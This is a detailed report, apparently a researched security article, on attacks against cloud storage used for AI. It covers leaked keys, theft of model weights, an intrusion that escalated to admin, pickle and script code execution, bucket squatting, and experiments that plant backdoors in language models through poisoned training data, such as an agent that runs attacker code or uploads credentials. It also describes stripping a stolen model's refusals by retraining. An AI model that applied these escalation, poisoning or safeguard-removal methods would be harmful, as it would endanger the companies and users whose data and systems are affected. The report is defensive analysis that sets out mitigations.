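In August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 Amazon keys that it had found in public places over the previous four years. All of them had worked when first found, and 88% still did. The company's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports a median age of five years for the keys that still worked, based on the 2,903 whose creation date the company could read.

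Of the keys, 768 gave full control of a company's AWS account. The typical key was much less dangerous. Among the accounts whose costs Truffle could see, the median bill for July was three cents, though fifty accounts had spent more than $1,000. Such a small bill suggests an abandoned experiment, which may be why nobody had cancelled the key.

Some live keys have limited use. AWS had already spotted 12% of the working keys that belonged to individual users and removed some of their rights. These keys still count as live because they pass the identity test.

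The company also reports finding 8,482 live Amazon keys on Hugging Face, compared with 3,343 in its dataset scan. The larger number appears to cover four years of findings, including keys that have since stopped working, so 3,343 remains the figure for the scan.

### How much AI storage is open

Fewer figures exist for AI storage specifically, and they are easy to misread. Tenable, a company that sells tools for finding cloud misconfigurations, reported in 2025 that 14% of organisations using Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using and adapting ready-made models, had at least one bucket of training data without an explicit block on public access. This block overrides more permissive settings. A bucket without it stays private unless the owner has also opened it, so the share of organisations whose training data strangers could read was probably well below 14%.

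Researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, look for individual cases of exposed storage. PetaPixel's *AI Image App Leaks 1.5 Million User-Generated Photos* (2026) describes a video app whose Google bucket held 8.27 million files and required no login. Cybernews' *AI aggregator leak exposed sex doll support chats and 18 million files* reports that Azure storage belonging to 302.ai, a company that resells access to AI models, was similarly exposed. Both companies closed the storage after the researchers contacted them.

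Cybernews also found "similar" flaws in about 72% of the several hundred Google Play apps it analysed. That figure appears to include apps with passwords or keys in their code, so the share that had left their storage open may be lower. PetaPixel doesn't explain how the researchers chose the apps, so the percentage may not apply to AI apps in general.

Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 535,480 publicly accessible buckets at several providers, with nearly 20 billion files in them. It did not separate AI storage from other storage. A total like this also includes buckets that are public on purpose, and a few very large buckets can account for many of the files.

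The most worrying files in that count, reported in SC Media's *Nearly 20 billion files exposed in misconfigured cloud buckets*, are the 685,047 that appeared to contain keys or other credentials. Nobody can tell from the number how many still work. But even one working key in an open bucket can give an intruder access to storage that its owner had correctly set to private. McDaniel (2026), in *AWS S3 Bucket Security*, cites an intrusion documented by the security company Sysdig that began with keys in a public bucket.

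## What an intruder gains by reading

An intruder who can only read a machine-learning team's storage can't change anything in it, but can copy the model, the data and any credentials that staff have left among the files. Which matters most depends on the owner. A company that spent $100 million on training has a great deal to lose if someone copies its model, while an insurer that adapted a freely available model has more reason to worry about its call transcripts.

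### What a copy of the model permits

In a report on protecting model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights of such a model needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights) to run it. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, but may not need to, since cloud platforms such as SageMaker typically store the two together.

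A thief who copies a model can run it without paying its owner or being watched. A company that offers a model over the internet can check customers' requests for signs of misuse and close accounts, but it can't see requests made to a stolen copy. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in running systems, points out that a competitor could also sell access to the copy at almost no extra cost.

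A thief can also use a private copy of a model to prepare attacks on the original. Hawkins mentions models that detect fraud or malware, where a thief can try one input after another on the copy until something gets past it, without the owner seeing the failed attempts. The thief can also calculate how each small change to an input shifts the result, which a hosted service normally doesn't reveal.

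In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security built an imitation of Proofpoint's email filter, studied it, and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the real filter let through. With the real filter's weights, they could have studied it directly instead of building an imitation. The case is recorded in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE.

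Finally, a thief can retrain the model. Chatbots learn during training to refuse dangerous requests, so the refusals are part of the weights. Further training on examples of compliant answers can weaken or remove them, though researchers are working on refusals that are harder to train away. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip out these safeguards and distribute the unrestricted model widely. The stolen copy also lacks any filters that run on the owner's servers.

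People can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its storage. In distillation, they ask the model a large number of questions and train another model on the answers. US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). But distillation produces only an imitation, and the provider can interfere by looking for accounts that send requests around the clock and switching them to a weaker model without telling the users. Someone who downloads the weights gets the exact model in a few requests.

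Theft matters much less if the model is already public. RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a model once its developer has released it. A thief who steals an insurer's adapted version of a public model gains only the adaptation. That may still be useful to a rival, since it could reveal how the insurer interprets its policies.

### How long the download takes

The size of a model file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. An intruder would need about 19 minutes to download it at 1 gigabit per second, and less than two minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

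The largest models take longer to copy. RAND expected leading models to reach terabytes, and copying one terabyte takes about two and a quarter hours at 1 gigabit per second. RAND thinks this size helps defenders, because large transfers are easier to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) makes the same point about an intruder who has taken over a machine that runs the model. Such a machine mostly sends out text, so a stream of many gigabytes looks odd.

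*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how a thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Storing each parameter in half a byte, for example, would shrink the 140 gigabytes to 35 and the download to under five minutes, with some loss of quality. But the thief needs a computer close to the weights to compress them.

The weights' size protects them much less in object storage, which is built to deliver large files. The insurer's serving machines may download the full set of weights every time they start. If an intruder downloads them using the serving identity, the main clue is an unfamiliar IP address in the log, which helps only if the insurer has turned on logging and somebody checks the log.

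### Who is able to steal weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. These range from a military takeover of the building to ordinary failures of cloud storage, such as exposed credentials, incorrect settings and extra copies with weaker protection. Weights sometimes still end up on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI-safety organisation FAR.AI.

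The experts rated how feasible each of the 38 methods was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-funded state operations. They judged eight methods likely to be feasible only for the two most capable classes. Anyone who finds an exposed key can try it, whatever their resources. The ratings are rough averages of opinion and assume an average technology company as the target, so they don't carry over directly to a lab with a large security team. The experts disagreed most about physical break-ins, spying and the abilities of states, but largely agreed about the digital methods and the danger from insiders.

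RAND also defined five security levels, each meant to withstand one class of attacker. A company at level 1 can resist amateurs, one at level 3 criminal gangs or insiders, and one at level 5 a state that has made it a priority target.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, but it has some support. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither fully meets level 3. In its August risk report, Anthropic conceded that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity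 Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases, however, the model spread from copies the developer had given to outsiders.

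The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have happened, because owners may not notice that someone has copied a file. Several national-security experts also told RAND that the great majority of the most capable state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Some of what makes a model valuable takes up much less storage than its weights. Notebooks and pipeline scripts can show how a team cleaned its data or which training methods worked, and an intruder can copy a folder of scripts in seconds. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and notes that, unlike weights, this knowledge generally can't be isolated in a single file.

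### What a copy of the data contains

In August 2026, researchers at Cybernews found an open Azure container belonging to the model reseller 302.ai. It exposed 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*.

Images, video and audio took up almost all of the space. The more sensitive material was in over 144,000 chat logs, which contained users' questions, the replies, the time and the model used. Some users had typed in their birth dates, contact details or home addresses. Another 26,000 compressed archives held conversations and the files people had uploaded. Some of the exposed documents discussed research on language models.

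Businesses had used the service too. The researchers found logs from a sex-doll maker's customer-support chatbot. The company's customers had probably never heard of 302.ai, and they had no way to check how it stored their messages.

At 1 gigabit per second, copying the whole container would take about two days. But a thief interested in people's secrets could skip the media files and copy the rest, roughly half a terabyte, in a little over an hour.

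Cybernews had no evidence that anyone malicious had accessed or downloaded the files, but its researchers had little way of knowing, because only a container's owner can see its access logs, if there are any. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* notes that nobody outside the company knows how long the files had been open or whether others found them first. The researchers reported the problem on 11 August, nine days after finding it, and first saw the container closed on 8 September, so TechRadar is too generous in calling the company's response prompt.

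Criminals can use logs that contain personal details to write convincing emails that mention a person's real problems. The owner can't undo this exposure by changing a setting. An insurer, for example, could replace a leaked key within minutes, but the intruder would still have any medical histories already copied.

### How credentials lead further in

A credential stored among the files can give an intruder access to other systems. In one attack that Hawkins describes, testers logged in to Azure with a data scientist's stolen credentials and opened a notebook that contained the login for an MLflow server in plain text. They used that login to download the company's models.

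MITRE records an older case involving Clearview AI, which makes a facial-recognition tool for police and other customers. In April 2020, researchers at the security company spiderSilk found that Clearview's code repository required a password but let anyone register an account. The repository contained working credentials, including keys to the company's cloud storage, which held 70,000 video samples. The storage also held finished and unreleased versions of Clearview's apps, according to Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps*.

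MITRE concludes that protecting a machine-learning system has to start with ordinary measures such as least privilege and multi-factor authentication, and the case supports that well. MITRE also warns that someone with access to training data could make the deployed model misidentify people at will, but this goes further than the facts in its entry. An attacker would have to change the data, and the entry doesn't show that the keys allowed this or that Clearview trained its model on these videos.

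### From a public bucket to an administrator's account

Keys in Clearview's code gave access to its storage. In the intrusion that McDaniel cites, the intruder found keys in the storage itself and used them to take control of an entire AWS account. Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstruct the attack in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. Their employer, Sysdig, observed it on 28 November 2025.

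The victim kept retrieval documents for its AI models in public S3 buckets, which also contained a working access key. The intruder had been searching for bucket names typical of AI tools. The key belonged to a user that the company had probably set up to automate its work with Amazon Bedrock. Brucato and Clark call it a test credential, but anyone holding it could look through most of the account's services and change the code of functions, the small programs that the Lambda service runs on demand.

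A Lambda function runs with the rights of the role attached to it, no matter who wrote its code. One of the victim's functions had an administrator's role. The intruder replaced the function's code with a program that created a new access key for an administrator and returned the key as its output. The first version picked a user with "admin" in the name but no administrator rights, and a later version succeeded. The intruder gained administrator access eight minutes after stealing the first key.

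Three minutes later, the intruder created an administrator account, so cancelling the leaked key would no longer have ended the attack. The intruder then collected stored passwords, logs, program code and internal files from S3.

Brucato and Clark count 19 identities in the attack: five users, and 14 sessions under six different roles. Spreading the activity across identities made it harder to follow, and the intruder could have stayed in the account with access to any one of them. The intruder also used a tool that changed the IP address for each request.

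About an hour into the attack, the intruder checked that the victim's account did not log the use of its paid AI models, then made 13 calls to nine of them, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1. The intruder next tried five times to start a very powerful server with graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, but AWS had none available. The intruder then started a smaller one at $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes, for reasons Brucato and Clark could not determine. The victim cut off the intruder's access 111 minutes after the attack began.

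The server cost less than $3 for those five minutes, but a month would have cost about $23,600. The stolen passwords and internal files were probably the more serious loss.

Brucato and Clark think the intruder used an AI model to write code and make decisions during the attack. Their best evidence is mistakes typical of such models, including made-up account numbers and a link to a nonexistent code repository. Sysdig sells tools for detecting attacks like this one, so it has an interest in stressing how fast such attacks happen, but the eight-minute figure comes from AWS's activity log. Few companies could investigate an alert in that time, so limits set in advance matter more than a quick response.

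The victim could have broken the chain at several points:

| Minutes after the first theft | What the intruder did | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Took a working key from a public bucket | Keeping the bucket private, or using a role with short-lived tokens so that there was no key to find |
| 8 | Changed a function's code | Letting only the identities that deploy code change it, and only in named functions |
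| 8 | Used the function to get an administrator's key | Giving the function only the rights its task needed |
| 11 onwards | Created an administrator and took over more users | Blocking most identities from creating users and keys, with alerts for any exceptions |
| 58 to 111 | Called the paid models | An organisation-wide list of permitted models |
| 102 | Started a graphics server | An organisation-wide list of permitted server types |

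The two lists would have worked even after the intruder became an administrator, because the account belonged to a larger organisation and AWS enforces an organisation's policies on every member account regardless of its users' rights. Logging model use would have helped the victim notice the calls, but an account administrator can switch the logging off.

### A market for stolen model access

In May 2024, Sysdig first described LLMjacking, its term for using a victim's paid models. It has since become a business. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article from September, cites Google researchers who found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, at which a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the stolen account.

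John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, said the group had seen a significant increase in such attacks in 2026. Some intruders install their own models on the victim's cloud servers instead of using the victim's models, and leave the victim to pay for the computing, much as earlier intruders used victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency. Hultquist attributed one such case to a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States.

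## How writing to storage leads to running code

An intruder who can only read a team's storage usually has to find a working key there to get any further, but one who can also write to it may not need a key. Some files that machine-learning teams store are programs, and others contain instructions that run when a program opens them. Anyone who changes such a file can run code on the next machine that opens it, with that machine's permissions.

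### Model files that contain instructions

Python, the main programming language for machine learning, has a built-in module called pickle for saving objects such as models to a file. Pickle saves a list of steps for rebuilding the object, and the computer that loads the file carries out those steps in order. Most steps are harmless, such as creating a list, but a step can also call almost any Python function, with inputs taken from the file.

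Legitimate models need to call functions during loading, for example to turn stored bytes back into a table of weights. An attacker can use the same kind of step to call a function that runs commands on the computer. This happens before the program can check whether it has received a model at all. The Python documentation warns people to load only pickle data they trust. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about the danger back to 2011.

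Kellas and colleagues cite malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an outsider control of the victim's computer. Someone who uploads such a model has to wait for others to choose it, but an intruder with write access to a company's bucket can replace a model that the company's machines already load.

Pickle is less common among new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle models in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Only the first figure includes older repositories, so the difference doesn't show that people have stopped using old pickle files. Neither study covers private buckets, where companies keep their own checkpoints and models.

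Some software now limits what a pickle file can do. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the leading framework for building models, has by default refused any function that isn't on a short list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that this setting would block. Some libraries turn the setting off so that their models will load.

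### Scripts and settings stored with the weights

Safer formats such as safetensors store the weights as plain data, with no instructions to run. But a model usually comes with other files, and some of those can run code too.

In January 2026, Unit 42 described flaws in three model libraries, one from NVIDIA, one from Salesforce and one from researchers at Apple and a Swiss university. Each library built the components named in a model's settings. The settings were supposed to name only the library's own components, but the libraries called any function named there. Two of the three worked only with safetensors files, so using that safer format didn't prevent the attack. The developers have fixed all three libraries, and as of December 2025 Unit 42 had found no malicious models that exploited the flaws.

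A model can also come with an ordinary script. Aqua Security found that SageMaker automatically runs a script with a certain file name when it loads a model from Hugging Face. This happens even if the user has turned off remote code in Hugging Face's software, because that setting doesn't control SageMaker. Aqua used such a script in a malicious model to tamper with jobs in AWS Glue, a data-processing service.

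Pipeline scripts and notebooks are already programs, so an intruder who can edit them doesn't need a flaw in a file format to run code. Many pipelines run on a schedule, for example to retrain a model every week, and in those the intruder only has to change a file and wait for the next run.

### Whose rights the code gets

The insurer from the earlier example gave its training and serving machines separate identities with limited rights. The table lists what an intruder could do in that setup by changing different files.

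| File the intruder changes | Where the code runs | What the code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline script | Training machine | Read the datasets, change the checkpoints and final weights |
| Checkpoint in pickle format | Training machine, when a job resumes | The same |
| Final weights in pickle format | Serving machines | Read the weights and retrieval documents, write to the user logs |
| Notebook | A data scientist's cloud machine | Anything the machine's identity may do, and sometimes anything the data scientist may do |

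An intruder can combine these steps. Suppose a leaked link lets someone change only the pipeline scripts. At the next training run, the changed script runs on the training machines and can replace the final weights with a malicious pickle file. Every serving machine that loads the file then also runs the intruder's code, even though the intruder never had a credential for the model bucket.

The insurer's limits still reduce the damage, because code that runs under either identity can't delete files or manage the storage.

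### Changed scripts in Azure Machine Learning

In 2025, the cloud-security company Orca Security tested how far an intruder could get in Azure Machine Learning with access only to storage. Its researcher set up a workspace, a machine to run jobs (a "compute instance" in Azure) and a ready-made text-processing pipeline that ran on a schedule. He then created a user who could read and write files in the workspace's storage account but had no other rights.

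Azure started each step of a pipeline by running a short script that it had placed in the storage account. The folders for these scripts had the same names in every workspace the researcher checked, so an intruder would know where to look. He used the account with access only to storage to replace one of the scripts, then waited for the next scheduled run.

The new script fetched a secret from the workspace's key vault, where Azure stores passwords and keys, and printed it in the job's log. Azure saved the log in the same storage account, so the user with only storage access could read the secret.

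In a second test, the researcher gave the compute instance a managed identity that also had access to a key vault outside the workspace. The changed script could read a secret from that vault too.

In the third test, the script gained the most access. Azure compute instances have a single sign-on feature, on by default, that lets code on the machine act as the person the machine belongs to. Here that person was the researcher, who had the Owner role for the whole Azure subscription. The script used his rights to make the storage-only user an Owner as well.

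Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* warns of "full subscription compromise under default configurations". Single sign-on was a default, but the result also depended on who had created the machine. If an employee with fewer rights had created it, the script would have gained only those rights. Orca carried out the attack in its own Azure account and doesn't report any real attack that used the method.

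### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft told Orca that this was intended behaviour, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the compute instance. Microsoft made this clearer in its documentation after Orca's report, and now tells customers to give access to a workspace's storage account only to people who may also use the workspace's machines and identities.

Microsoft also changed Azure Machine Learning to take a snapshot, or copy, of each component's code and run scheduled jobs from that. Editing the original script no longer affects those jobs unless someone registers or updates the component again. Microsoft promised to turn off single sign-on by default in a future version.

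Orca says the snapshots essentially fix the problem, but it still advises customers to restrict write access because a changed script could affect future jobs. Microsoft says Azure Machine Learning keeps snapshots in the workspace's default storage account. If jobs run from those copies, someone with write access might be able to change them instead. Orca doesn't say whether it tried this.

Orca agreed with Microsoft that customers need to secure their identities and storage, but replied that the attack had worked in a supported setup with default settings. It also pointed out that the second test had reached a key vault outside the workspace, so the attack went beyond the storage and machines that Microsoft treats as a single unit.

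The two companies agree about what happened in the tests but disagree about whether customers could have been expected to foresee it. Microsoft's rule makes sense, because a machine that runs code from a storage account can't be safer than that account. But Azure's access settings don't make the rule obvious. The usual role for someone who needs to write files is called Storage Blob Data Contributor, which doesn't suggest the right to run programs. An administrator at the insurer might give it to a contractor who labels training data, without realising that the contractor could then change code.

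Microsoft's rule also doesn't fully account for the third test, in which a user with only storage access gained the personal rights of the machine's owner. Those rights extended far beyond the workspace. Orca is right that a warning about storage access doesn't prepare customers for that, and Microsoft's promise to change the single sign-on default suggests that it saw a problem there too.

If Microsoft's rule is correct, weak storage credentials put more than the stored files at risk. A leaked account key gives a stranger at least as much access to the files as Orca's test user had, so the stranger could also run code on the machines that run code from the account.

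### Notebooks in the same storage account

Notebooks have a similar problem, which the snapshots don't solve. Azure Machine Learning keeps notebooks in a file share, a shared folder that is stored in the workspace's storage account and appears in the web interface. *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, by the security testing company NetSPI, explains that anyone who can write to this folder can edit the notebooks, even without any rights in Azure Machine Learning itself.

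A notebook consists of separate blocks of code, and many people run all the blocks with one click. NetSPI's researchers added a block to a notebook through the storage account and marked its code and output as hidden. The owner would see a small sign that an extra block had run but not what it did. If the notebook runs on a schedule or as part of a pipeline, the added block runs without anyone clicking.

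The added code could act as the machine's managed identity or, if the person who ran the notebook was signed in on the machine, as that person. A separate team reached this similar result through different files, which supports Orca's finding about single sign-on. Turning off single sign-on can keep the intruder from getting the user's token, but the intruder can still get the managed identity's token.

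NetSPI also found that a user with the Reader role, which is supposed to allow only viewing, could get this far. A workspace stores the credentials for its storage, and two other researchers, Aled Mehta and Christian Philipov, had shown that Readers could retrieve some of them. Microsoft had fixed that by the time NetSPI looked into it, but NetSPI found another address where Readers could still get the key to the storage account with the notebooks. With that key, a Reader could edit a colleague's notebook and run code as that colleague.

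Microsoft fixed this promptly after NetSPI reported it, so Readers can no longer get the key this way, but people with write permission in the workspace still can. The fix didn't change where the notebooks are stored, so someone who gets write access to the file share another way, such as with a leaked account key, can still edit them. NetSPI demonstrated the technique in its own workspace and doesn't mention any attacks on real customers.

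### A model uploaded to a stranger's bucket

Orca's and NetSPI's tests began with someone who had access to the victim's storage. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* (2026) describes an attack in which the victim's own software sent the model to the attacker, who needed no access to the victim's storage or any other part of the account.

The attack was possible because no two buckets at Google can have the same name, even if they belong to different customers. In an attack called bucket squatting, an attacker who can predict which name a victim's software will use creates that bucket in advance and waits for files to arrive.

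Unit 42 found the flaw in Google's Python software kit for Vertex AI, which customers install on their own machines to work with the platform. Before registering a model, the kit uploads it to a temporary bucket. If the customer didn't choose a bucket, the kit built a name from the project ID, the region and some fixed text. It then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

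The attacker needed to know the victim's project ID, which is often public. The attack also worked only if the victim relied on the default bucket name and didn't yet have a bucket with that name in the region. Such a bucket is commonly missing when a project is new or starts using another region.

In Unit 42's test, the researchers created the expected bucket in their own project and opened it to anyone with a Google Cloud identity. They also set up a small program that ran whenever a file arrived. The program had to be quick because Google's service would soon retrieve the model from the bucket.

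| Time after the upload | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The victim's software uploaded the model |
| 0.8 seconds | The attacker's program detected the file |
| 1.4 seconds | The program replaced it with a malicious pickle file |
| 2.5 seconds | Google's service read the replacement |

The program finished with about a second to spare. The test model was only 601 bytes, far smaller than most real models, so the timing could differ in practice.

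The victim saw nothing unusual and deployed the model. As soon as the serving machine loaded the file, the attacker's code ran and sent the machine's access token to the attacker. The researchers used the token to read the files of other models deployed in the same Google-managed project, including a complete set of trained weights. They could also list the names of the victim's database tables and see who had access to the data.

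Here the customer's software failed to check that it was sending files to the right storage account, whereas most of the weaknesses described so far let the wrong person into an account. The attacker never had to log in to anything that belonged to the victim, so the victim could have protected every key and still lost the model.

Unit 42 confirmed the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the kit, the latest at the time, and reported it to Google on 5 March 2026. Google fixed it in two steps. Version 1.144.0, released on 31 March, added a random string to the bucket's name so outsiders couldn't predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added a check that the bucket belongs to the customer.

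The ownership check addresses the cause directly, since it works even if an attacker learns the name. The random string is also useful because, with a predictable name, an attacker could still create the bucket first and make the customer's upload fail.

Customers have to install the new version themselves, because the faulty code runs on their machines. The Hacker News advises them to check everywhere they use the kit, including notebooks and training pipelines. It also reports that Unit 42 saw no real attacks that used the flaw.

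### Earlier cases of bucket squatting

Aqua Security had found the same mistake at Amazon two years earlier. *Bucket Monopoly* describes flaws in six AWS services, including SageMaker and Glue, that Aqua reported in February 2024. Most of the services built their bucket names from a fixed prefix, the customer's account number and the region. AWS doesn't regard account numbers as secret.

Glue's bucket stored the Python scripts that the service ran for its customers. In Aqua's test, a program changed each script after it arrived in the attacker's bucket, and Glue then ran the changed version with the rights the customer had given the job. The AWS website still displayed a temporary copy of the original script, so a customer would have seen the change only when trying to edit the script.

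AWS had 33 regions at the time, and an attacker could create a bucket for each one the customer hadn't used yet, then wait for the customer to start using one. By the end of June 2024, AWS had fixed all the flaws except one in CodeStar. It was retiring that service and no longer let new customers create projects in it. AWS told Aqua that it was still investigating whether anyone had exploited the flaws and would contact any affected customers directly.

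Google's upload flaw also had a close predecessor in Vertex AI. It affected Vertex AI Experiments, a feature for comparing training runs, in versions 1.21.0 up to but not including 1.133.0. Google Cloud announced it in its *Security bulletins* on 20 February 2026 as CVE-2026-2473, its number in the public catalogue of software flaws. In *Kicking the Bucket*, Omer Amiad of the security company Focal Security explains how the flaw worked.

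Experiments saved its results as pickle files in a bucket with a predictable name. An attacker who had created the bucket first could add malicious code to those files. The code would run when an engineer opened the experiment, possibly on the engineer's laptop. The upload flaw instead let an attacker run code on Google's serving machines.

Both flaws involved a default name built from the same parts. Google had fixed the flaw in Experiments by version 1.133.0, but Unit 42 found that the upload function in version 1.139.0 of the same software kit still used a predictable name without checking the owner.

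Amiad found two more cases at Google that didn't involve model files. One was in Gemini Enterprise, a service that answers questions using a company's own data. It copied data from some sources through a bucket with a predictable name, where an attacker could have read or changed the data before the service used it. The other was in Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs. If a customer connected a program to a storage folder without naming a bucket, an attacker could have read and changed the files in that folder. The program's public web address contained everything needed to guess the bucket's name.

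According to Amiad, Google fixed all three of his findings before anyone could exploit them in real attacks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also lists no exploitation in its assessment of CVE-2026-2473, which is included in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). But a victim would have struggled to notice such an attack, because the files and any logs of who had read or replaced them would have been in a bucket that belonged to the attacker.

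## How stored data and models are altered or destroyed

An intruder with write access can do serious harm without running any code. Criminals have deleted and encrypted companies' cloud data for ransom. The evidence for subtler tampering with training data, trained weights or the documents a model retrieves comes from experiments.

### Changing training data after the checks

The insurer's staff clean the old letters and transcripts, then save the result in the data bucket, where it may stay for weeks before a training run. If an intruder adds examples to the cleaned file during that time, the training program uses them without further filtering.

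Poisoning means changing training data to make a model behave as an attacker wants. The attacker may want a general fault, such as an assistant that wrongly tells people they aren't covered, or a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Staff are less likely to notice a backdoor because the model behaves normally in everyday use.

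An intruder can also relabel existing examples, which leaves their number unchanged. Developers often train chatbots on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack that marks the other answer as better whenever the question contains a trigger.

Microsoft advises customers to scan files before they enter a training pipeline. Its scanner looks for malware, so it would not detect a training example that pairs a letter with a false answer.

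### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a certain percentage of its training data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

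The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the larger ones saw far more clean text. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and trained each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

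Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random pieces of text. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 pieces, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The share of the training data was tiny:

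| Model | Training data | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion pieces | 0.0035%, or 1 in 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion pieces | 0.00016%, or 1 in 620,000 |

The backdoor worked about as well in both models, although the poisoned share of the training text was more than 20 times smaller for the larger one. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could make up for the extra clean text.

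Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data. Write access to the storage removes that difficulty, so an intruder could add thousands of documents as easily as 250. The low number matters mostly because so few poisoned documents are hard to find. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest dataset would contain around 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

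The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a fairly harmless fault, and the leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers also tested the models straight after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

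### A more harmful backdoor

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), who included some of the same researchers, poisoned only the pretraining data and used clean data for the later stages of training. This produced an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program when a request mentioned a file path containing a particular company's name.

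The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data, or roughly half a million documents. They gave the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, 32 attempts at each request. It produced the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of requests, and in about half of all attempts.

The backdoor failed completely in all five setups with 250 poisoned documents, though the team trained only one model for each. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of requests.

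A more complicated behaviour that has to survive further training seems to need many more than 250 documents, so that figure is not a general rule for poisoning a model. The experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from the behaviour's complexity and how much from the further training.

It is also unclear how well poison would survive in much larger models. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor worked better in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a different kind of poison, which made models favour one named thing over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

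### Poisoning a company's own dataset

The insurer would fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. The backdoor made an agent upload the user's credentials once the date reached 2026.

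In 161 training runs, the agent never learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did with about 1,000 or more. As in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often uploaded credentials before the chosen date too, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

Other backdoors need less poisoned data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. A later round of training on clean pairs of answers disabled the backdoor.

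Suppose the insurer's dataset has 5,000 examples. Staff might notice if an intruder added 1,000 more, but changes to 90 existing examples would be much easier to miss.

### Changing the finished weights

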